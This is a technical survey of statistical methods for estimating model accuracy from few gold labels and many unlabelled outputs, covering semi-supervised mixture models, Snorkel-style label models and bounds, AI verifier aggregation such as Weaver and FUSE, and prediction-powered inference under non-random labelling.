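Three of the two-class tasks used Boston hospital records. The classifiers predicted whether an emergency patient would be admitted, would die or need intensive care within 12 hours (the "critical outcome"), or would return to the emergency department. The paper gives the return period as 30 days in one place and three days in another. The other two tasks were detecting toxic comments and predicting whether a molecule inhibits the SARS coronavirus. Each task had seven to nine classifiers.

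The methods had 20, 50 or 100 gold labels and 1,000 unlabelled cases. Shanmugam and colleagues compared the estimates with the classifiers' performance on thousands of other labelled cases, and repeated everything with 50 random splits. Averaged over the five tasks, the errors in estimated accuracy were, in percentage points:

| Method | 20 labels | 50 labels | 100 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
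| SSME | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Bayesian calibration | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| AutoEval | 5.3 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 5.4 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Gold labels alone | 5.9 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Majority vote | 5.9 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Active testing | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Dawid–Skene | 7.5 | 6.9 | 6.3 |
| Welinder and colleagues | 12.9 | 13.4 | 9.6 |

Bayesian calibration uses the labels to adjust each classifier's probabilities. AutoEval is Boyeau and colleagues' version of PPI. Pseudo-labelling fits a regression from scores to gold labels and applies it to the pool. Active testing selects the cases for an expert to label. The majority vote here gives more weight to classifiers that did well on the labelled sample.

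The team also estimated AUC, calibration error and the area under the precision–recall curve. With 20 labels, SSME had smaller errors than the labels alone on all four measures in all five tasks. The headline figure, an error 5.1 times smaller, is the average of 20 ratios that range from 1.1 to 11.5, so the largest ratios dominate it. Averaging the fraction of error that remains instead gives 32%, a reduction of about 3.2 times.

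The abstract also says that SSME's error is 2.4 times smaller than the next best method's, but the results section says that the next best method's error is 2.4 times smaller than that of the labels alone. The detailed results support the second version. The next best method there is Bayesian calibration, and SSME's error is closer to 2.1 times smaller than that method's.

SSME's error hardly changes between 20 and 100 labels. Part of the error comes from the pool itself, since even gold labels for every case would leave an error of about 0.6 or 0.7 points on most of these tasks. SSME's error was close to that floor for predictions of critical outcomes (0.7 points) and returns to the emergency department (0.5 points). On toxic comments and molecules it was about 2.3 points, three times the floor, and five times as many gold labels didn't reduce it much, as would be expected if the error came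 from bias.

The classifiers in the two most successful tasks were also well calibrated, with errors under 2 points. SSME starts from their probabilities, so its starting point was probably close to the right answer. But SSME doesn't depend entirely on good calibration. In a separate test with predictions of people's income, it did better than the average of the classifiers' probabilities when the team deliberately distorted those probabilities.

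### Where SSME did worse than its labels

| Task and measure | Gold labels | Error with SSME | Error with labels alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Molecules, accuracy | 100 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Molecules, calibration error | 100 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Molecules, precision–recall area | 50 | 21.1 | 15.0 |
| Molecules, precision–recall area | 100 | 20.7 | 11.5 |
| News topics, accuracy | 100 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| News topics, calibration error | 100 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
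| Photographs, accuracy | 20 | 8.8 | 6.6 |
| Photographs, accuracy | 50 | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| Photographs, accuracy | 100 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

The photograph task had nine classes and four classifiers, so the scores had 32 dimensions. With about a thousand cases, most points have no close neighbours, so kernel densities work poorly. Shanmugam and colleagues replaced them with a normalizing flow, a neural network that reshapes the scores into bell curves, and the error fell to between 2.1 and 2.7 points. But the flow never beat the kernels at estimating accuracy on the two-class tasks, and on the molecules its error was between 10 and 21 points. An evaluator with 20 labels would struggle to tell which version was more accurate.

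SSME's error also depends on the width of its kernels, which it sets with a standard automatic rule. On toxic comments, Shanmugam and colleagues tried another automatic rule and two fixed widths, and all three increased the error. With 50 or 100 labels, each gave a larger error than using the labels alone.

On the same task, using more classifiers reduced the error, from 4.7 points with two to 2.2 with all seven. Fitting the model to one classifier at a time gave an error of 6.7 points with 20 labels, compared with 6.0 for the labels alone. Its error was also higher than that of the labels alone with 50 and 100 labels.

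An average over seven classifiers can also hide errors in comparing them. Two of the toxicity classifiers were almost equally accurate, at 88.3% and 88.1%. With 20 labels, SSME's average estimates were 86.5% for the first and 91.7% for the second. These estimates varied by only about 2 points between splits, so an evaluator would have wrongly concluded that the second was clearly better, by about 5 points. Estimates from the labels alone were also higher for the second, by 3 points, but they varied too much for anyone to rely on the difference.

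### Subgroups and language models

Hospitals often want to know whether a classifier works equally well for different patients, but a sample of 20 labeled patients may include nobody from a small group. Shanmugam and colleagues estimated how well the classifiers of critical outcomes performed by age, sex and race. Estimates from the labels alone had errors 5.3 times as large as SSME's for sex, 2.6 times as large for race and 2.4 times as large for age. Bayesian calibration was almost as accurate as SSME for race and age.

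The comparison overstates the advantage of both methods, because the "labels alone" estimate for a group with no labels was the figure for all patients. SSME also applies the same relation between scores and outcomes to everyone. If the same score means a higher risk for women than for men, SSME will miss the difference, which is one of the faults a fairness check is meant to find.

The language-model study used two tasks with more than two classes. In one, four versions of DistilBERT, a small language model, judged the logical relation between sentences. In the other, four classifiers sorted news articles into four topics. One classifier was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and the other three were simple classifiers that used OpenAI's numerical representations of the text.

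Averaged over both tasks, SSME reduced the error from using the labels alone by a factor of 2.3, compared with 1.3 for majority vote, the next best method. Most of the gain came from the sentences, where the error in the accuracy estimate with 20 labels fell from 7.5 points to 2.0. None of these models graded free-form answers, so the study doesn't show how SSME would work with an AI judge.

### How unlabelled data can raise the error

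As with Dawid and Skene's method, the groups that a mixture model finds may not be the right and wrong outputs. Suppose that an earlier model's right outputs scored around 4 and its wrong ones around 0, with hardly any overlap. The evaluator reuses these two score distributions for a new model and estimates only the share of right outputs. The new model is also right 80% of the time, but 800 of its 2,000 wrong outputs are persuasive enough to score around 4 too.

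The pool now has 8,800 high scores and 1,200 low ones. The mixture model reads this as an accuracy of 88%. The 200 gold labels say 80% on average, but because the two groups barely overlap, the fitting procedure gives each unlabelled output as much say as a gold label. The combined estimate is therefore roughly a weighted average of 80% and 88%:

| Unlabelled outputs | Average estimate | Standard error | Typical error (root mean square) |
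| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80.0% | 2.8 points | 2.8 points |
| 200 | 84.0% | 1.8 points | 4.4 points |
| 1,000 | 86.7% | 1.0 points | 6.7 points |
| 10,000 | 87.8% | 0.3 points | 7.8 points |

Each addition to the pool makes the estimate more precise and less accurate. All 200 gold labels are correct, and the pool outvotes them.

*Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models* (Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo, 2003) analysed this effect in classifiers trained on labelled and unlabelled data. It showed that unlabelled data can increase a classifier's error, even where more labelled data would reduce it, because the unlabelled data can worsen the bias. Evaluations that use the same kind of model have the same problem.

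Giving unlabelled outputs less weight reduces the error. SSME has a setting for this but uses full weight. In the example, a weight of 0.02 would make the 10,000 outputs count as 200, and the estimate would still be 4 points too high. Letting the model adjust the curves also helps, since a wrong output that scores 4 is then strong evidence that the curve for wrong outputs should be wider. But the unlabelled outputs still pull the model towards whatever curves fit the histogram best.

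PPI would work here. If a score above 2 counts as a pass, PPI++ would give an unbiased estimate with a standard error of about 1.9 points.

But with very few labels, PPI gains little. In the table of two-class tasks above, AutoEval's error was only about half a point lower than the error from using the 20 gold labels alone, while SSME cut that error by three quarters. AutoEval did better than SSME where SSME's bias was large and there were more labels. With 100 labels, AutoEval's error was smaller on the molecules (1.9 points against 2.4), the news topics (2.7 against 3.4) and the photographs (2.7 against 8.0).

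### What a held-out check can detect

An evaluator can check the mixture by fitting it without some of the gold labels and comparing its estimates with those labels. Comparing overall accuracy is a weak test. With 50 held-out labels, the standard error is 5.7 points, so even the 8-point bias in the example would often go undetected. Detecting a 2-point bias four times out of five would take about 3,100 labels. With that many, the evaluator could estimate accuracy from the labels alone, with a standard error of 0.7 points, and would no longer need the mixture.

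Checking the labels at each level of the score reveals more. The mixture in the example implies that almost every output scoring around 4 is right. But among 50 held-out labels, about four should be for wrong outputs with high scores, and the chance of seeing at least one is 98%. The check works here because the mixture's error is concentrated where its predictions are most confident. If the predicted chances were a few percentage points off at every score, 50 labels wouldn't show it.

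Comparing the fit to all the data with the fit to the labels alone can also warn that the model is wrong, and it needs no extra labels. *Towards well-specified semi-supervised model-based classifiers via structural adaptation* (2017) points out that when the model is wrong, the two fits move further apart as the pool grows. In the example, the estimate moves by 7.8 points, nearly three times the standard error of the labels-only estimate, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 20 labels, however, the standard error would be 8.9 points, and the evaluator could mistake the same shift for an improvement in the estimate.

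The held-out labels can also remove the mixture's bias, if the evaluator applies PPI with the predicted chances as the cheap labels.

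## Evaluating with hand-written labelling rules and a label model

Experts often recognise what they are looking for by signs they could write down, such as a telltale phrase or a database entry. Programmatic weak supervision turns these signs into rules that a computer can apply to millions of texts. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) built the best-known system of this kind, *Snorkel*, to produce training data. Using its labels to score a classifier is riskier, because the classifier may have learned the rules' mistakes.

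### Rules that vote or abstain

One of Snorkel's example tasks is to decide whether a medical article says that a chemical causes a disease. A rule might look for the word "causes" between the two names. It votes "true" if the chemical comes first and "false" if the disease does, and it abstains if the word isn't there. Two other rules might look the names up in a database. One votes "true" if the pair is listed under "causes", and the other votes "false" if it is listed under "treats".

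Rules overlap and disagree, so Snorkel fits a label model, a statistical model of how the rules' votes depend on the unseen true label. Like Dawid and Skene's algorithm, it estimates each rule's accuracy from agreements and disagreements, then gives every text a probability of being "true". In the simplest version, the calculation for each text leaves out any rule that abstains on it.

*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) replaces the repeated fitting with the three-classifier identity. Its system, FlyingSquid, estimates the rules' accuracies 170 times faster on average than earlier systems.

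The last step is to train a classifier on the label model's probabilities, so it can also label texts on which every rule abstains. Using gold labels, Ratner and colleagues found that Snorkel's classifiers came, on average, within 3.6% of the performance of classifiers trained on large hand-labelled datasets. Their design assumes the user has a small labelled set for developing rules and a separate one for testing the classifier.

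Mistakes in the labels matter less in training than in testing. If the rules mislabel a random 10% of examples, a classifier can still learn the right pattern, because the mistakes follow no pattern. But even a perfect classifier would get only 90% accuracy when tested against those labels.

Label models usually require the share of each class as an input, and Chen and colleagues assume these shares are known in their comparison of labelled and unlabelled data. If the rules grade a model's outputs as right or wrong, the share of right outputs is the model's accuracy, so the label model requires the number that the evaluator wants to estimate. This problem does not arise when the rules label messages as abusive or not in order to evaluate a filter, because the share of abusive messages is a different number from the filter's accuracy.

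### A filter that copies the rules

Suppose the rules for such a filter look for insults on a list. They miss abuse in polite language and catch some friendly teasing. To keep the arithmetic short, treat them as one rule that votes "abusive" if a message contains a listed word and "harmless" if it doesn't. Among 1,000 messages, the counts are:

| | Listed word | No listed word | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
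| Abusive | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Harmless | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

Suppose also that the label model is perfect, so it gives a message with a listed word a 75% chance of being abusive (120 of 160) and any other message a 9.5% chance (80 of 840).

One filter, trained on the rule, has learned to flag exactly the messages with a listed word. Another filter makes no mistakes. The evaluator could count how often each filter agrees with the rule, or could credit each decision with the label model's probability that it is right:

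| | Filter that copies the rule | Perfect filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True accuracy | 88% | 100% |
| Agreement with the rule | 100% | 88% |
| Average credit from the label model | 88% | 79.5% |

Both scores rank the worse filter higher. The filter that copies the rule misses 40% of the abuse, but the rule misses the same messages, so the two always agree. The perfect filter gets only 79.5% from the label model because the probabilities don't show which 120 of the 160 messages with listed words are abusive. It flags the right 120 but gets only 0.75 credit for each, and only 0.25 for each of the 40 it correctly lets through.

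*Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (Maia Polo, Maity and colleagues, 2023) describes the general problem. The unlabelled data show how the filter's decisions relate to the rules' votes, and the label model shows how the votes relate to the truth. Neither shows how the decisions relate to the truth among messages with the same votes, so the filter's accuracy is not identifiable, even with a perfect label model and unlimited unlabelled messages.

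The average credit would be correct if a message's text gave no information about abuse beyond what the votes give. But if the rules and the filter use the same text, this assumption also means that no filter can beat one that copies the rules, so there would be little point in training a filter.

A small set of gold labels is enough to distinguish the two filters. In a random sample of 100 messages, the filter that copies the rule should make about 12 mistakes and the perfect filter none. For the filter that copies the rule, using the label model's credits as proxy labels in PPI++ would reduce the number of gold labels needed by only about 3%.

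### The lowest and highest possible accuracy

Maia Polo and colleagues don't assume anything about the missing relation. They calculate the lowest and highest accuracy that it allows:

lower bound = the smallest possible P(filter's decision = true label),

upper bound = the largest possible P(filter's decision = true label).

The search covers every joint distribution of texts, votes and true labels that matches the observed texts and votes and also matches the label model's relationship between votes and true labels.

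With two classes, the answer is simple. Take all the messages with the same votes, and let f be the share that the filter flags and q the share that the label model says are abusive. Then, within that group,

highest accuracy = 1 − |f − q|,

lowest accuracy = |f + q − 1|.

The overall bounds are the averages of the group bounds, weighted by group size. For the perfect filter, f and q are both 0.75 among the 160 messages with a listed word, so 120 are flagged and 120 are abusive. In the best case, these are the same 120 messages. In the worst case, only 80 messages are both flagged and abusive, the smallest overlap possible among 160, and the filter is right only on those 80. Among the other 840 messages, the 80 flagged and the 80 abusive might not overlap at all, leaving 680 right decisions. The filter's accuracy is therefore between 76% and 100%. For the filter that copies the rule, both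 bounds are 88%, because it flags every message in one group and none in the other.

The same approach gives bounds on other measures. The perfect filter must catch at least 80 of the 200 abusive messages, so its sensitivity is between 40% and 100%. For harder cases, such as those with many classes, the method finds the bounds by numerical optimization.

Within a group, the width of the range is twice the smallest of f, 1 − f, q and 1 − q. The overall range therefore can't be wider than twice the error rate of the best labels the rules can provide. In the example, those labels are wrong on 12% of messages, and the perfect filter's range has the maximum width of 24 points. More messages would make each bound more precise but wouldn't bring them closer together. Only better rules, or a filter that follows the rules more closely, can do that. (The paper has a general limit on the width too,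 based on how uncertain the true label remains given the votes, but it is very loose. In the example it allows a range of 168 points.)

The team tested the method on AG News, where a classifier sorts news articles into four topics, and SemEval, where it identifies nine kinds of relation between words. They compared Snorkel's label model with one fitted to gold labels:

| Dataset | Label model | Lower bound | Upper bound | Accuracy on gold labels |
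| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AG News | Snorkel | 42% | 90% | 76% |
| AG News | Fitted to gold labels | 46% | 95% | 80% |
| SemEval | Snorkel | 36% | 70% | 56% |
| SemEval | Fitted to gold labels | 54% | 78% | 72% |

(The accuracies differ within a dataset because each label model also supplied the labels for training the classifier.)

Every range contains the true accuracy, but a range from 42% to 90% is little help in deciding whether to use a classifier. Even when the team used gold labels to fit the label model, the AG News range was 49 points wide. When the team fitted it without them, the evaluation still used some gold labels, because the share of each class came from the labelled training data.

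The bounds were close together on three other tasks: spotting spam among YouTube comments, commercials in video and rallies in tennis footage. They were far apart for film reviews and the chemical–disease task, but could still help with some decisions. For the film reviews, a threshold of 0.5 gave the highest upper bound, and the lower bound barely changed with the threshold, so 0.5 was a sensible choice.

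On the YouTube comments, the team used three different prompts to get votes from Llama 2 13B, but the bounds from these votes alone were too wide to be useful. Adding five good hand-written rules narrowed the bounds and moved them upwards, whereas adding random votes did not.

Choosing between classifiers is easier than measuring one, because the evaluator only needs to know which is better. Maia Polo and colleagues trained 8 small neural networks for each task, or considered 40 combinations of network and threshold where the measure was F1. They then picked one by its lower bound, by the midpoint of its bounds, by its average credit from the label model, or by its performance on 100 gold labels. The chosen classifiers performed as follows on the test data:

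| Task and measure | Lower bound | Midpoint | Label model | 100 gold labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AG News, accuracy | 77% | 78% | 77% | 77% |
| Film reviews, accuracy | 72% | 73% | 73% | 72% |
| Yelp reviews, accuracy | 81% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Tennis rallies, F1 | 76 | 76 | 75 | 71 |
| Commercials, F1 | 96 | 96 | 96 | 91 |

The bounds clearly beat 100 gold labels on the two video tasks, where the ranges were narrow. But the label model's average credit did almost as well there, so the advantage seems to come from good rules rather than the bounds. On the other three tasks, all four methods were within a point of each other, possibly because the candidates were about equally good.

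### An error in the label model

These bounds account for the unknown relation between decisions and true labels, but they assume the label model is correct. Maia Polo and colleagues prove that if the label model's probabilities are off by at most δ for every pattern of votes, each bound shifts by at most a constant times δ. For accuracy with two classes, the formulas above give a constant of 1, so if the probabilities are never off by more than 5 percentage points, neither bound shifts by more than 5 points.

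A shift of that size can matter a lot when the range is narrow. Suppose the label model in the example gives messages without a listed word a 2% chance of being abusive instead of the true 9.5%. This could easily happen if several rules rely on similar word lists, because their shared mistakes would look like accuracy. The bounds become:

| | True accuracy | Bounds, correct label model | Bounds, faulty label model |
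| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter that copies the rule | 88% | 88% to 88% | 94.3% to 94.3% |
| Perfect filter | 100% | 76% to 100% | 82.3% to 93.7% |

Neither range now contains the true score. The upper end of the perfect filter's range is below the score of the filter that copies the rule, so an evaluator would confidently choose the wrong filter. The evaluator could not detect the error from the width of the ranges.

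Using many rules is also a problem. Ten rules that can each vote either way or abstain can produce 59,049 patterns of votes, and many of those patterns will occur in few messages or none. The team suggests using a small set of carefully chosen rules.

### How far reported gains depended on gold labels

Research on weak supervision has usually relied on gold labels for evaluation. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, examined five training methods on eight English-language datasets from WRENCH, a standard benchmark for weak supervision. These methods learned from the rules' labels, but researchers had used separate gold-labelled validation sets of 178 to 12,000 examples to choose the training settings and decide when to stop training.

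Zhu and colleagues chose the settings using gold labels, using the rules' labels, and at random. With gold labels, every method produced classifiers that were more accurate than the rules. With the rules' labels, the classifiers were barely better than the rules, and no better than those with random settings. In this direct test, the rules were therefore useless for comparing classifiers.

Another of their experiments suggests why. A language model trained on the rules' labels may at first match the gold labels better than it matches the rules, because of its earlier training on language. With further training, it matches the rules more closely and repeats their mistakes. A check against the rules would favour the later, less accurate version.

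They also found that training directly on the full gold-labelled validation sets beat all the weakly supervised methods in almost every case. On most of the classification tasks, training on about 10 gold labels per class was enough to match or beat COSINE, one of the best of those methods, which used the same labels only for validation. Training on the rules' labels first and the gold labels afterwards helped, but with 50 gold labels per class the gain was under 1% on six of the eight datasets.

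In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) replied that the benchmark tasks were too easy. They measured how many gold labels a classifier needs to do as well without the rules as with them. On four of six older tasks, fewer than 200 were enough. Two harder tasks, sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types and product reviews into 31, required more than 1,000. For finding unfair clauses in terms of service, a classifier trained on 200 gold labels alone had an F1 score of 35, and adding the rules raised it to 58.

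Better rules also raised the number. On a task about chemicals and proteins, it rose from about 800 to about 1,600 after the team rewrote the rules with advice from a neuroscience PhD student. The choice of label model mattered less. Majority vote and the Dawid-Skene method did best, ahead of the Snorkel and FlyingSquid label models.

The two papers reach different conclusions about the value of rules for training, but both measured performance with gold labels. Each test set in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark has between 1,607 and 17,402 gold labels.

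### Combining AI verifiers

Label models have recently been used to choose between a language model's answers. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer each question 100 times and used 33 verifiers to pick an answer. The verifiers were AI judges and reward models (models trained to score answers). Their system, Weaver, turns every score into a pass or a fail, drops verifiers that pass nearly everything or nearly nothing, and fits a label model that assumes the rest err independently. It then picks the answer with the highest estimated probability of being right.

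Averaged over four benchmarks, the answers Weaver picked were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 68.4% for the first answer and 91.9% for a perfect choice. These results don't show that the label model's probabilities are accurate. If the label model overstated every answer's chance of being right but ranked the answers in the same order, Weaver would pick the same answers, but an evaluator who averaged the probabilities would overestimate the model's accuracy.

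Weaver also estimates Llama's accuracy, the overall share of right answers, from a small set of gold labels. It uses the same labels to set the pass mark for verifiers that give scores, and it uses the accuracy estimate to help decide which verifiers to drop. An evaluator therefore couldn't use Weaver to estimate the model's accuracy without labels, because that accuracy is one of its inputs.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues say that gold labels are needed for 1% of the questions, or 5 to 10 questions. Each question has 100 answers, so 5 questions require 500 gold labels. These take little work to get if the benchmark has an answer key, but much more if an expert has to read every answer. In one of their tests, the share of correct picks was 79.0% with a standard pass mark, 84.5% with labels for 1% of the questions and 87.5% with labels for 5%. Labelling more than 5% made no difference. In another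 test, the share was 87.5% with labels for only 1%. A variant that sorts questions by difficulty needs gold labels for every answer to measure that difficulty.

The label model requires fewer labels than learning the verifiers' weights directly. When the team learned those weights from 1% of the gold labels instead of all of them, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average. In *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026), another team extended the method by letting the verifiers abstain, as Snorkel's rules can.

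In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) reran Weaver's code and found mistakes in the published tables. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, they got 64.1% instead of the published 72.1%. That would lower Weaver's average across four benchmarks to 85.7%, below the 86.7% of OpenAI's o3-mini, whereas the published average was above it.

They also tested Weaver on 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro giving 50 answers to each. An answer picked at random was right 52.1% of the time, while Weaver's pick was right 51.2% of the time, even with gold labels for 5% of the questions. Picking answers by a plain average of the verifiers' scores also did no better than random, at 51.4%.

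FUSE itself uses no gold labels. It starts from Jaffe and colleagues' method, which on its own did worse than a plain average of the verifiers in 7 of 10 tests, probably because the verifiers shared mistakes. To reduce this problem, FUSE uses a consequence of independence. If three verifiers err independently, then

T / Cov₁₂ = (1 − 2p) J₃,

where T is the average product of the three deviations, as before, and p is the share of right answers. The right side depends only on the third verifier, so the ratio should stay the same whichever two verifiers accompany it. FUSE adjusts each verifier's pass mark to make these ratios as constant as possible. Constant ratios don't prove that the verifiers are independent, however, since verifiers that all follow the same faulty source would produce them too.

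With Llama 70B's answers, FUSE came within 1.2 points of Weaver on all five benchmarks. With answers from a smaller Llama model, FUSE was 9 points better than Weaver on one set of mathematics problems and almost 7 points worse on GPQA. On Humanity's Last Exam, FUSE's picks were right 54.3% of the time, about 2 points better than random. With only 649 questions, some of that gain could be chance.

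## When the labelled outputs do not represent the ones being evaluated

PPI removes the judge's bias because a random labelled sample has, on average, the same judging errors as the pool. But the labelled outputs are often not a random sample. Experts may have graded the outputs that were quickest to grade, the ones that users complained about, or the outputs of last year's model.

### How a skewed sample biases the correction

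Suppose half the outputs in the running example are easy and half are hard, and the model is right on 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones. In every 100 easy outputs, the judge passes one wrong output and fails one right one. In every 100 hard outputs, it passes 15 wrong ones and fails 7 right ones. Overall, the judge still has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60.

If an expert labels only easy outputs, the judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out in the labelled sample. PPI then leaves the judge's estimate at 84%, although the true accuracy is 80%.

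Labels from user complaints are worse. Suppose users report 20% of wrong outputs and 2% of right ones. Only 29% of the reported outputs are right, and the judge overstates accuracy among them by 27 points, so PPI subtracts far too much. With 200 labels from each source, the average estimates would be:

| Outputs with gold labels | Gold labels alone | PPI | PPI++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample | 80% | 80% | 80% |
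| Easy outputs only | 95% | 84% | 86% |
| Outputs that users reported | 29% | 57% | 41% |

The correction removes part of the bias in both cases, but the interval does not reflect the rest. When only easy outputs are labelled, PPI's standard error falls from 2.5 points to 1.1 because the judge makes few mistakes on them.

The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 80% with the reported outputs if the judge's sensitivity and specificity were the same among them as in the pool. They are the same as long as users' choice of which outputs to report depends on nothing that affects the judge's verdict other than whether the output is right.

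Song and colleagues tested this kind of selection on their house-price data. They made expensive houses two, five or ten times as likely to have a known price, then estimated how price relates to income and other features. Every method gave biased results, including the one that used only the known prices, and the bias generally grew as the selection became stronger.

An evaluator can look for warning signs by comparing the labelled sample with the pool on every feature observed for both. In the example, the judge passes 95% of the easy outputs and 56% of the reported ones, against 84% of the pool, and 200 labels are enough to detect either gap. But a sample can match the pool on every visible feature and still contain too many correct outputs. Song and colleagues therefore call the assumption largely untestable and advise justifying it by how the sample was drawn.

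### Weighting each label by its chance of selection

Labelling some outputs more often than others does no harm if the evaluator knows how much more often. Suppose the expert labels 50 of 5,000 easy outputs and 150 of 5,000 hard ones, choosing at random within each group. On average, 72.5% of these 200 outputs are right, and the judge overstates their accuracy by 6 points. If the evaluator treated them as a random sample, the accuracy estimate would be 72.5% from the gold labels alone and 78% from PPI.

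But each easy output had a 1% chance of selection and each hard one a 3% chance. The evaluator can correct for this by counting each easy label as 100 outputs and each hard label as 33. With these weights, the gold labels give 80% and the judge's average error is 4 points, so PPI also gives 80%.

This is inverse-probability weighting, which the earlier section on PPI used with the same weight for every label. In general, let π be an output's chance of selection, and let D be 1 if the expert labels it and 0 otherwise. Then

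estimate = average over all outputs of [ C + (Y − C) × D/π ].

D is 1 with probability π, so D/π is 1 on average. Each term therefore averages C + (Y − C), which is the gold label Y, no matter how inaccurate the judge is.

The proof assumes that every output has some chance of selection. If the expert labels only easy outputs, no weight can correct for the missing hard ones. The proof also assumes that selection does not depend on the gold label except through features that the evaluator used to set π, so it does not apply to the user reports.

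Sometimes an evaluator inherits labels without knowing each output's chance of being labelled, but believes that this chance depended only on recorded features, such as the output's topic or length. The evaluator can then estimate the chances from those features. Song and colleagues describe "doubly robust" versions of PPI that also model the gold labels. These give the right answer in large samples if either the model of the chances or the model of the gold labels is correct.

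### Labelling where the judge is unsure

Once the weights remove the bias, the evaluator is free to choose the chances that give the most precise estimate. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, show that with N outputs in all, the variance is

( Var(Y) + E[ (Y − C)² × (1/π − 1) ] ) / N.

If the judge is right about an output, that output adds nothing to the second term, so labels are most useful where the judge is likely to be wrong. The best π is proportional to the square root of the judge's average squared error on outputs with the same features. For pass/fail labels, this is the square root of the chance that the judge is wrong.

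In the example, the judge is wrong on 2% of easy outputs and 22% of hard ones. The square roots of these rates differ by a factor of 3.3, so the best split of 200 labels is about 46 easy and 154 hard. This split lowers PPI's standard error from 2.5 points to 2.2, so matching the original standard error would take about 22% fewer labels.

An evaluator doesn't know these chances and has to guess them from the judge's stated confidence or from past mistakes. A bad guess can cause a large error in the estimate. Suppose a confident judge passes an output, which then gets a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection. If it is selected and the expert finds it wrong, that one label counts as 10,000 outputs and lowers the estimate for a pool of that size by 100 points. Zrnic and Candès guard against this by mixing the rule with random selection. If half of each output's chance comes from random selection of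 200 in 10,000, no label can move the estimate by more than one point.

They tested the method on a survey, census records and protein structures, hiding most of the true values and revealing those that the method selected. The labels saved at the same precision were:

| Quantity | Saved against PPI | Saved against random labels alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election | about 25% | over 85% |
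| Approval of Donald Trump's messaging | about 25% | over 70% |
| Link between age and income | over 60% | about 80% |
| Link between two properties of proteins | 20–25% | over 75% |

These gains depended on a good predictor. When Zrnic and Candès trained the survey model on only ten people's answers, using the model's uncertainty to choose whom to ask did worse than choosing at random. Retraining the model after every 100 new answers fixed the problem, and the method then needed about 30–35% fewer labels than PPI.

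### Choosing test cases one at a time

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) uses predictions only to choose which cases to label. The estimate is a weighted average of the model's measured losses on those cases, where the loss might be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expert labels one case at a time, and each label can influence which case is chosen next.

The weights have to allow for the fact that nobody labels the same case twice. With N cases and M labels in total, the m-th label gets the weight

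1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [ 1/((N − m + 1) q) − 1 ],

where q is the chance that this pick would fall on this case. There are N − m + 1 cases left at that point. If the pick is random, q is one over that number, the bracket is zero and the weight is 1. A case with twice the random chance gets a weight of about one half when labels are few.

The ideal rule picks each case with probability proportional to its loss. If the loss only counts errors, the rule would pick only wrong answers, and a single weighted label would give the exact error rate. Following this rule requires already knowing the answers, so Kossen and colleagues predict the losses with a second model, which they call a surrogate.

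With a group of networks as the surrogate, each trained only once, the method needed about a quarter as many labels as random selection on two simpler image collections, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Using the evaluated model's own uncertainty was less reliable, and did worse than random selection for one network trained on only 250 pictures of clothing. That network was sometimes confidently wrong, so selecting by its uncertainty tended to miss the cases that mattered most. A random forest, a much simpler kind of model, was the best surrogate there, apparently because it made different mistakes from the network.

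In the tests by Shanmugam and colleagues described earlier, active testing did worse than a plain random sample.

### Grouping outputs by score

A simpler design sorts the outputs into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, apply PPI++ within each group, with a separate weight λ, and combine the results:

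estimate = sum over groups of (group's share of all outputs) × (PPI++ estimate for the group).

If each group gets labels in proportion to its size, the estimate's variance in large samples is never higher than that of ordinary PPI++, and it is lower unless every group has the same average gold label and the same average cheap label. The evaluator can also give more labels to groups where the judge's errors vary more. The best number of labels for a group is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of Y − λC within it. Fisch and colleagues estimate that standard deviation from the judge's confidence.

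They divided the examples into ten groups by the judge's score and tested the method on summaries, answers with citations, and photographs of galaxies. In the three tests, PPI++ without stratifying gave intervals up to 10%, 20% and 25% narrower than those from gold labels alone. Stratifying made them up to 20%, 30% and 35% narrower. On the summaries, the method with 300 labels was about as precise as 600 labels used alone.

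Much of this gain may come from the grouping itself. In the running example, suppose the expert labels 168 outputs that the judge passed and 32 that it failed, the same 84% to 16% split as in the pool. The evaluator averages the gold labels in each group and weights the two averages by the groups' sizes. This estimate uses the judge's verdicts only to form the groups, yet its standard error is 2.3 points, the same as for PPI++.

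Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how much the more elaborate methods improve on this simple average in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They used three datasets of people's preferences between chatbot answers, and 19 question-answering systems whose answers people had checked against the cited evidence. In the main tests, they revealed a quarter of the human labels and formed ten groups by score.

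On the preference data, leaving out the score groups raised the average squared error by 7% to 62%. For one question-answering system, it nearly tripled the error. With the groups included, even the best possible linear correction, calculated from all the human labels, lowered the squared error by only 1% to 5.3%. Corrections that the evaluator could fit in practice helped less, and some raised the error slightly.

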